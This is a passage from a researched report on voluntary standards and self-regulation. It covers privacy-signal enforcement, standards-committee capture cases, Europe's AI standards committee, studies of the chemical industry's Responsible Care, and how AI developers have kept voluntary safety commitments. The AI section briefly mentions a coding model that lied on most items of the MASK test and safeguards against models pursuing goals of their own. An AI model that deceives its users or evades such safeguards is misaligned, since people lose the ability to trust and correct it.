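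California's attorney general first penalised a company for ignoring the signal in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) reviewed seven of the attorney general's settlements and found that the early ones were mainly about whether a company offered an opt-out at all, and the later ones about whether it worked in all the company's systems. Disney, for example, accepted the signal, but its opt-outs only partly worked, according to Mondaq. It agreed to pay $2.75 million in February 2026.

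A separate state agency, CalPrivacy, also enforces the law. In 2026 it fined the ticketing company PlayOn Sports $1.1 million, the vehicle manufacturer Polaris $910,986 and the car rental company Hertz $1.55 million, in each case partly for failing to act on opt-out signals. Investigators once saw the "Decline All" button on Polaris's website set off a tracker that sent data to Meta. De La Torre (2026) notes in *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* that the agency counted at least five violations for every affected visit, because one tracker could pass a visitor's data to several companies.

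These fines are small for a company like Hertz, which takes in billions of dollars a year. But Hertz must also test its opt-outs every quarter and publish how many requests arrive through signals, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). The agency ordered the clothing retailer Filson to stop passing data from customers' devices to advertising companies until it could certify that it complied.

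Compliance is still far from complete. In September 2025 California, Colorado and Connecticut began jointly investigating businesses that appeared to be ignoring the signal (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Announces Joint Investigative Privacy Sweep*, 2025). From January 2027 another California law will require browsers to offer an opt-out signal, so Google, Apple and Microsoft will have to support one whether or not they helped develop it.

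Unlike Do Not Track, which the leading firms joined, Global Privacy Control was backed by a law and did not include the largest browser makers. Both differences could have affected the outcome, but the fines more directly explain why companies such as Hertz now have to test whether their opt-outs work.

### Electrical conduit and boilers

Members of a standards group can also use a safety rule to keep out a competitor. The National Fire Protection Association, a private American organisation, publishes the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities copy into law. Many insurers will not cover buildings that break it. In 1980 the code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls, and a manufacturer proposed allowing plastic conduit too. Plastic was easier to bend and, its maker said, cheaper to install, but there was some scientific reason to fear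 that it would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. An association panel approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting.

Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit. Allied's 155 recruits included the wife of a sales director. The steel companies paid over $100,000 in fees and expenses, and group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. None of the recruits spoke at the meeting to explain their objections. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

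The plastic manufacturer, Indian Head, sued. A jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly because it genuinely believed plastic was unsafe, but that it had still subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade. The jury awarded $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law triples. Allied argued that influencing a code that governments adopt is lobbying, which antitrust law protects. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. A company may present accurate scientific evidence to a private standards group, but if it fills the meeting with voters who share its financial interest, antitrust law applies to the harm the resulting standard does in the market.

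The association approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. The steel companies had delayed a competitor by three to six years. Some of that delay may have been useful because there were doubts about fumes, but the vote had not settled them. The two dissenting judges feared that the ruling would discourage people with technical knowledge from helping to write codes.

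In an earlier case, only two well-placed people were needed to influence how a safety code was interpreted. McDonnell & Miller had for decades dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In 1971 a competitor, Hydrolevel, won one of its customers with a version that had a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller vice president was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code. He and the subcommittee's chairman drafted a letter asking whether the code allowed a time delay. The chairman then wrote the reply himself, warning that the water could fall to a dangerous level during the delay.

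The society sent the reply on its own letterhead without checking it, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. The society told Hydrolevel the next year that the code did not forbid time delays, but the damage continued, and Hydrolevel eventually sold its assets for salvage value. In *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), a majority of the US Supreme Court held the society liable for what its officials had done in its name, even if it had neither approved nor benefited from their conduct. Justice Powell objected that a nonprofit organisation could be crippled by one fraudulent answer to any of the 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code.

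In both cases an established firm argued for the stricter reading of a safety rule because that reading kept a competitor out. Aidan Gomez of Cohere expressed a similar worry when he called the leading American AI developers a cartel. The rulings give excluded competitors a remedy, but they protect the public less when a rule is too weak. Indian Head had lost sales and could afford to sue. If every firm on a committee prefers a lenient rule, none of them has a reason to go to court, and the people at risk may never hear what the committee discussed.

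### Europe's AI committee

CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to write European AI standards. In 2023 the European Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those in education or critical infrastructure, and amended the request in 2025. The committee's choices matter because a company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law.

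CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the members, and their code of conduct prohibits participants from revealing who else was at a meeting or whom they work for. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of business lobbying, instead searched LinkedIn and other public sources for its report *Bias baked in* (2025) and identified 143 people who said they were involved.

| Where they worked | People | Share |
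|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society groups | 13 | 9% |
| Elsewhere, or unclear | 29 | 20% |

Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four people on the committee, Amazon had two and Google had at least one. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person there. The count leaves out anyone who did not mention the committee online, so the shares are approximate.

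A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One expert described a meeting in which people from seven countries gave very similar opinions and turned out to have the same manager. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said that a company with its own policy on a subject could offer it as a first draft and set the terms of the discussion. He also warned that a company could follow every step for detecting bias and still sell a biased system, because the standards tend to prescribe procedures rather than results.

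The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, accepted some of this criticism. He said large corporations usually had more resources than nonprofit groups, and that many participants preferred standards about best practice to enforceable requirements. But he pointed out that the committee had published an overview of its unfinished work, which was very unusual for a standards committee. The Commission defended industry's majority as a natural feature of technical standards and said civil society was better represented than in other areas of product safety.

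After a complaint from the campaign group, the EU's ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025. The European Commission replied that seven of its officials followed the committee's work as non-voting observers. It had organised a review of all drafts in February 2025, but had no documents showing whom the experts worked for. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the matter was still open on 27 November 2026.

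The standards are also late. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026. Academics quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* said beforehand that the standards would not be ready. A new calendar set strict time limits for resolving comments, according to a newsletter from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2025). In 2026 the EU postponed the requirements for most high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and the rest to August 2028.

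The large companies are probably not to blame for all of this delay. European standards take six years on average, and the Commission wants to cut that to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). In August 2026 JTC 21 was five years old and had been working on the Commission's request for about three, so it was not unusually slow, though it was late for the AI Act. It also had to turn fundamental rights into technical requirements, which European committees had little experience of doing.

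### Whether the strongest firms should be inside

The best argument for including leading firms is that they know things other members do not. This is probably more true of AI than of plastic conduit, which independent laboratories could buy and burn in tests. Only a frontier developer can describe in detail how it trains and tests its unreleased models, and a committee without that information may write a rule that nobody can follow or that misses the main danger.

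But a committee can use a firm's knowledge without giving it control. The 230 people the steel companies recruited to vote contributed no evidence. A few non-voting engineers could have explained the risk of toxic fumes. The Forest Stewardship Council limits companies' power by giving environmental and social groups equal weight. JTC 21 could at least disclose its members' employers, so that the opinions of seven people from one company no longer looked independent. Leading firms may refuse to join on such terms, though, and a consortium then has to decide how much control to give them in exchange for their knowledge.

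A second argument is that firms are more likely to implement a standard they helped write. Do Not Track only partly supports this, since member firms implemented the setting but not the restraint on tracking. Similarly, an AI developer that joins a consortium might be more likely to adopt a common format for incident reports but no more willing to delay a release.

Strong firms inside a committee may also have a reason to delay a costly safety rule, since they save money until the committee agrees on it. Companies have less reason to delay a standard for something like a plug, because they all lose potential customers until they agree. Yet committees writing internet standards slowed down as commercial interests grew, even though their members generally wanted compatible products.

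A member therefore has more reason to compromise if it will dislike what happens when talks fail. If the Do Not Track group failed, advertisers could carry on as before. The original AI Act put more pressure on companies because its high-risk requirements would apply in August 2026 even without standards, and showing compliance without them would be harder. Postponing the requirements removed much of that pressure. The academics at Birmingham wanted the Commission to write its own specifications, through a more open process, if the committee's standards were not ready. Companies on the committee would then have less to gain by stalling, because the Commission could go ahead without them.

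## Statistical studies of voluntary programmes and standards committees

Case histories can't show how often a voluntary programme changes what its members do, because writers prefer famous contests to quiet failures. To find out, researchers need many firms, both inside and outside the programme, and a measure of conduct that doesn't come from the programme. The American chemical industry has both. Since 1987 its larger plants have had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and several of the main studies use these figures.

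### How membership can mislead

Firms choose whether to join a voluntary programme, so members and non-members usually differ before it has any effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of an industry's 100 firms are modernising their plants and cutting pollution by 10% a year, while the other 60 are cutting it by 2%. A new programme attracts 30 of the modernising firms and 10 of the others, and has no effect on any of them. Its members still cut pollution by an average of 8% a year, compared with 3.3% for non-members. The programme looks very effective only because firms that were already improving faster were more likely to join.

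The bias can also make a useful programme look harmful. If only 10 of the modernising firms join, along with 30 of the slower ones, and the programme adds one percentage point to every member's yearly cut, members average a 5% cut and outsiders 6%.

One remedy is to compare each group with its own past. In the first example, the members were already cutting pollution by 8% a year before they joined, so this comparison correctly shows no change. But the method fails if firms join just as they are about to change for some other reason. Another remedy is to use what economists call an instrument, which is something that pushes a firm to join but has no direct effect on the pollution being measured. Good instruments are hard to find.

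### Responsible Care before outside audits

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body of the American chemical industry, created the Responsible Care programme in 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes required firms to keep reducing waste, for example, but did not say by how much, and each company assessed its own progress once a year.

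The association tightened the programme slowly. According to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, there was no deadline at first, and only a consultant knew how each company was doing. In 1996 the board set a deadline for the end of 1999 and decided to give the names of lagging firms to one of its committees, which urged them to do more. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and circulate the list among them. Some firms reportedly resigned under this pressure, but the association said it had expelled nobody.

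King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared every plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business. Members of the industry's voluntary programme improved slightly more slowly than non-members after it began, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This second estimate depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. The safer reading is that the study found no sign of members improving faster.

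Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half. After 1990, non-members raised their yearly rate of improvement by about 11 percentage points and members by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members by drawing attention to the firms that had not joined. If so, a consortium can affect how holdouts behave without recruiting them, although in this case the holdouts' emissions were public.

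The study acknowledges that its models explain only a small part of why some firms improved more than others. It also acknowledges that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticise the data on output because a plant whose production fell by 20% might report the ratio of its output to the previous year's as 0.8, 8 or 80.

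Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used an instrument to deal with membership bias. If, for example, local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, and its membership also covers a plant in Louisiana, where nothing else has changed. Pollution at the Louisiana plant is therefore a fairer test of the programme. They found no reduction in pollution per employee from membership, and in several versions of the analysis members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7–9% higher than it would have been without membership, which roughly offset one year's average decline of 6%. In a later version with more plants, they estimated that membership raised total pollution by 15.9%. The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't make it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana, which may not be true of a company with a central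 engineering department.

The results for accidents are very different. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods suggest that the programme helped, but they differ greatly on how much.

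One possible reason for the contrast is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its staff, whereas a steady release of chemicals mostly harms the neighbours. A firm that learns how to prevent explosions will want to use that knowledge even if nobody checks. By the same reasoning, AI developers would more readily follow rules against failures that hurt them, such as the theft of their models, than rules that mainly protect outsiders.

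Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical company's accident did more damage to others in the industry after a major crisis, and that this damage decreased after the industry set up its programme. Members may have earned some of this protection by having fewer accidents. But King and Lenox had warned that a trade association can protect its members by influencing public perception instead of addressing the underlying problem, and the pollution figures fit that warning.

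### Responsible Care after outside audits

In 2002 the association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, announced that independent auditors would check its members. Responding to Lenox's findings, a representative cited a new management system and outside verification of security, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Certification began in 2005. All members had to complete audits of their headquarters and a sample of plants by the end of 2007, then renew their certificates every three years.

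This change allowed researchers to compare members before and after the audits, using non-members to estimate what would have happened without them. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

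| Study | Sample | Years | Comparison | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants | 1987–1996 | members and non-members | members improved slightly more slowly, or no differently |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 2,735 plants | 1988–2001 | members' and non-members' plants, corrected for who joins | no fall in pollution per employee, and a rise in some versions |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants | 1988–2001 | members' and non-members' plants, corrected for who joins | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants |
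| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants | 1996–2010 | members and non-members, before and after audits | no discernible effect on emissions |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants | 1996–2010 | members and non-members, before and after audits | no significant effect on accidents |

These results do not prove that audits are useless. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, not how much it emitted. The law also already required non-members to do much of what the programme required. In an earlier draft, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite an estimate that laws and regulations covered 75% of Responsible Care's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. The draft also contains some signs of lower emissions among members in 2009 and 2010, so the audits may have taken several years to work, but this result did not appear in every version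 of the analysis.

The draft's sample would also miss any benefit that comes from audits driving careless firms out of the association. It excludes plants that moved between members and non-members, and counts firms as members only if they obtained certification, so a careless firm that left to avoid the auditors would not appear in the comparison. The draft also lacks membership lists for 2002 to 2004, the years between the announcement and the first compulsory audits, when firms might have started to prepare or decided to leave.

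### Which firms join

A programme suffers from adverse selection when it attracts the least desirable members. A company with a poor record may join to look respectable, or to be able to show in a lawsuit that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox found that in 1990 the firms in Responsible Care polluted more than others of their size in the same line of business, and also tended to work in dirtier parts of the industry. Members were also larger, more specialised in chemicals and better known (measured by asking business students which companies or brands they recognised). Firms with the worst records and those with the most reputation to lose both had reasons to join.

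King and Lenox did not find that dirty firms rushed to join the programme or that clean ones left it during the next six years. The programme seems to have started with a disproportionate number of heavy polluters and kept them.

Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003) and concluded that those without explicit sanctions, such as expulsion, tend to attract firms that pollute more. This is plausible, but four programmes is a small sample, and they differed in many ways besides their sanctions. According to Nash's account of the codes, chemical distributors had to stop dealing with customers whose practices were inconsistent with their code, while textile manufacturers only had to describe how they had worked with suppliers and customers. Textile manufacturers could also belong to their association without adopting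 its code. About a third adopted it, mostly suppliers to brands such as Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes. A clean textile company might have joined the programme to please these customers, regardless of the sanctions.

Trade associations also find it hard to threaten expulsion, because their members fund them and antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another. An association that expelled its largest member would lose that company's dues and any influence over its conduct. The threat is most believable against small firms, so it may have the least effect on the firms that pose the greatest hazard.

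### ISO 14001, where auditors come first

ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing a company's effects on the environment, and facilities must pass an outside audit to be certified. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that certified facilities complied better with government regulations than they would have without certification. They describe the standard as a club whose members share a good reputation that outsiders cannot use. Their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, reports that members also pollute less on average.

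Researchers disagree about whether certification reduces pollution. A review by Vidovic and colleagues cites two careful studies, by Potoski and Prakash and by Toffel, in which certified facilities cut emissions more than uncertified ones. It also cites work by King and others in which certification had no such benefit. Some earlier favourable studies relied on questionnaires, probably answered by the same managers who had decided to seek certification. The main difficulty for Potoski and Prakash is membership bias, since a facility organised enough to pass an audit may already have been better at following regulations.

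Responsible Care helps test whether audits explain why facilities certified to ISO 14001 perform better. The chemical industry association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, and companies could satisfy both with a combined audit. However, the association required audits of companies that were already members, while facilities choose whether to seek ISO certification. If ISO 14001 looks effective mainly because well-run facilities volunteer for it, requiring the same kind of audit for everyone in an existing programme should change very little, and that is roughly what happened in the chemical industry. The overlap with existing laws could also explain the result, but the comparison is a reason to be cautious about crediting the audits for everything certified facilities do better.

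Reviews of many programmes are not much more encouraging. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined results for more than 30,000 firms and found that non-participants had 7.7% better environmental performance than participants, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). How a programme monitored its members also appeared to matter. Coglianese and Nash concluded in *Motivating without Mandates* that studies that detect a benefit usually find a small one, and that the most effective programmes depend on community pressure and the threat of regulation.

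Rewards don't guarantee many members either. Performance Track, the EPA's programme for good performers, had only about 500 facilities after nearly eight years, while ISO 14001 had about ten times as many in the United States. Coglianese and Nash note that the two had fairly similar requirements and that the EPA offered greater rewards. Some firms may not have wanted to invite closer attention from their regulator.

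### Commercial stakes in standards committees

Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) examined why the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, took longer to produce them between 1993 and 2003. He used participants' email addresses to estimate how commercial each working group was. He then compared the group's standards with its other publications, which companies have less reason to fight over because they do not set standards. Standards took longer relative to these other documents where commercial participation was greater. Simcoe linked the slowdown to disputes over who would gain from each standard as business moved onto the internet.

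Working groups that attracted many companies may also have had harder technical problems, and the comparison documents can only partly correct for this. A delay also does not show that time was wasted, because companies with money at stake may find faults that others miss. Still, Simcoe's result suggests that a consortium without the strongest firms could finish its standard sooner, which would be an advantage for AI if those firms then followed the standard.

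A firm that stays out of consortia may lose influence in formal standards committees. In *Competing Through Cooperation* (2008), Leiponen studied companies in the Third Generation Partnership Project, a formal group that writes specifications for mobile phone networks. Companies with more links to other members through outside consortia had more influence on the specifications. The main reason to doubt that the links caused this influence is that a company determined to shape a standard will probably both join more consortia and work harder in the formal committee. If the links do matter, a firm that stays out gives up some of its say over later formal standards, a loss that the network models do not include.

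### Audits, expulsion and industries with few firms

The chemical studies provide little evidence that programmes relying on self-assessment reduce harm to outsiders, and they suggest that adding an audit of management systems is not enough. The evidence that expulsion works is weaker, because it comes largely from comparing a few programmes, and Responsible Care never provided a direct test. The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King summarises his research, says that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. This is consistent with the evidence, but no study has randomly assigned programmes different combinations of audits and penalties.

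King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's safety body, which a detailed case study credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute has twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. However, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that almost all firms in a concentrated industry usually join a programme at about the same time, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with.

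A small industry may have too few firms to show whether a safety standard works, even if some of them stay out. Suppose six companies develop the most capable AI models and three sign a standard. Researchers later rank all six by how safely they behave, and the signatories take the top three places. If the standard had no effect and membership were random, this would happen one time in 20, which only just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. With five companies and two signatories, the signatories would take the top two places by chance one time in ten. Membership is not random, so the evidence would be weaker still. More years of data would help only a little, because a company's conduct is usually similar from one year to the next.

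The averages in these studies are also weak evidence about leading firms. If a programme changed nothing at 800 ordinary plants but prevented a disaster at the most dangerous one, the average effect on emissions would be close to zero. Responsible Care's members also tended to be the larger and better-known chemical companies. The studies therefore mostly compare big members with smaller firms outside the programme, which is the opposite of a consortium whose strongest competitors have stayed out.

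King and Lenox doubted that anyone could repeat their study in many other industries, because few industries have to publish as much about their conduct. AI developers have no long public record comparable to the chemical industry's emissions data, so researchers have mostly had to score them on what they choose to disclose.

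## How AI developers have treated voluntary safety commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House about testing, securing and reporting on their models. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The promises carried no penalties and nobody set up a way to check them, so they resembled the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme before it had outside audits.

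### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two people scored every answer separately, agreed on 76% of them and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

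Every company reported what its models could do, which it would want to advertise anyway. The companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%, though the paper also gives a figure of 22.9%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

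A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that guards its model weights well but says nothing about it gets the same score as one that leaves them exposed. The total also favours companies that publish a lot, because seven of the 30 questions are about public reporting and only three are about protecting weights. Some promises were too vague to score with confidence. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

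The bigger problem is that the study includes no companies that refused to sign and no scores from before the commitments, so it can show how much signatories disclosed but not whether signing changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fit the first group's existing business practices better. The chemical industry studies had the same problem with firms that were already improving when they joined.

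### Safety frameworks after Seoul

Companies made more demanding promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories, eventually 20 of them, agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how they would do this. By November 2025, eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

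Signing the Seoul commitments probably led the other companies to publish safety frameworks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks when the Seoul summit opened. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with published or announced frameworks by November 2025, and over half of the frameworks had appeared that year, when the Seoul deadline fell. New laws in Europe and California may have added to the pressure to publish.

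The companies' safety frameworks committed them to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall with known methods. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. Several measured their risks relative to those of competitors, which would allow standards to slip across the whole industry.

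These scores are for companies' documents, and a company could do more or less than it writes down. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, covers nine developers, seven of which it lists as Seoul signatories. Two years after the summit, it recorded that Anthropic and Meta had substantially implemented their frameworks, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still working on theirs. Z.ai and Mistral had not published one. Much of this information came from the companies.

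### What happened when the rules became expensive

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. The company committed to put specified safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. In February 2026 it released a third version without the commitment to pause. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense to keep unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

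Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

Requiring every competitor to pause at the same threshold would mostly resolve Kaplan's objection but not Karnofsky's, because each company would still gain by finding that its own model fell just short. Resolving Karnofsky's objection would require someone other than the developer to measure the model.

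OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since supported the option of slowing down if other leading developers do the same under terms everyone can verify, but none has offered to go first. A conditional promise protects a company from the disadvantage of pausing alone, but every company can keep such a promise without anyone ever pausing.

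Gallagher, drawing on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, describes three other cases in which a framework seemed to require more than the company did:

- xAI said in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. It said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.
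- OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity in February 2026, which under its framework appeared to call for safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods.
- Google released an improved version of its Deep Think mode the same month without publishing a new risk evaluation. It first said that the evaluation of an earlier model applied, then that it had done further tests.

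A watchdog looks for breaches, so this list is weak evidence of how often companies follow their rules. Developers have also held models back. In 2026, after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic gave up sales by doing so, though it went on developing new models. In all three disputes, no independent body could decide who was right before the model's release.

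### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following May. Members must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, have a proven commitment to safety and be willing to contribute to the group's work, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists four areas of work: biological risks, cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks.

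The Frontier Model Forum mostly produces knowledge. It has announced research grants and a series of technical reports on how to write and apply safety frameworks. In March 2025 it announced an agreement among members to share information about flaws in their safeguards, attempts to gain unauthorised access to their models, and dangerous new capabilities. In February 2026 it said members had shared such information, but did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident they had reported.

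The group currently cannot make a member do anything, and a member that ignores a technical report risks, at most, the disapproval of five other companies. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) notes that the group has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. He wants Congress to supply all three and turn it into a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA.

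Thomas counts Elon Musk's xAI as the only major frontier developer outside the group, although he seems to mean American companies, since leading Chinese developers are not members either. It is unclear whether xAI ever applied, or whether the others would have accepted it. Its absence matters most for the sharing agreement. If one member discovers a way around the safeguards that most models use, the agreement gives it a channel for warning the other five, but not xAI.

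In the White House study, the six Forum members took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. But the Forum admits only large developers that have already shown a commitment to safety. Membership also earned some companies a point directly, because one of the 30 questions was whether they belonged to a body that shares information about risks.

### Signing and refusing the European code

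The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows a better comparison, because some leading developers refused it. The EU published the code in July 2025, a few weeks before the AI Act began to impose duties on companies that provide such models. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers, while the third, on safety and security, is only for the few with the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that companies can show they comply with the Act by signing and following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other routes. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

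Euronews (2025) counted 26 early signatories, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Anthropic signed too. No Chinese company was on the list, according to TechInformed.

Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's AI code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). If he was right about its scope, Meta could reasonably choose to do only what the law required. The code may also have appealed less to Meta because the company published the weights of its leading models at the time, and a developer cannot easily monitor a model that anyone can download and change. However, Mistral also publishes weights, and it signed the code.

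xAI signed the safety and security chapter because it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, and dismissed the rest as "overreach". This looks odd if safety duties are the ones that companies most want to avoid. But the Act imposed those duties on xAI anyway, so signing the chapter added little to them and offered some legal protection. The chapters it rejected deal with documenting its models and respecting copyright, and it may have seen more commercial risk there.

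Both companies must still comply with the law despite refusing. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a provider that hasn't signed the code must demonstrate compliance through other means, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. A Commission spokesperson warned that companies that do this might face more regulatory scrutiny, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*.

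The difference had narrowed further by late 2026. In August, the Commission gained powers to inspect models and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, its AI Office sent providers its first formal questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents some of these providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. The code thus became the standard for Meta too, although Meta had rejected it.

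Signatories still faced scrutiny. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Meta, meanwhile, stayed in the European market. *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν* (Κωστάκη, 2026) reported that month that Meta had told the Commission it would soon launch its Muse agent in the EU.

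### Whether signatories behave better

The Future of Life Institute's index allows a rough comparison of the two groups. Seven experts graded nine developers on evidence available up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents and a company survey. An A is worth 4 points and a D is worth 1.

| Developer | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul commitments | European code | Published framework | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
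| Anthropic | member | signed | signed | yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | member | signed | signed | yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | member | signed | signed | yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | member | signed | refused | yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | no | signed | no public position | no | 0.88 |
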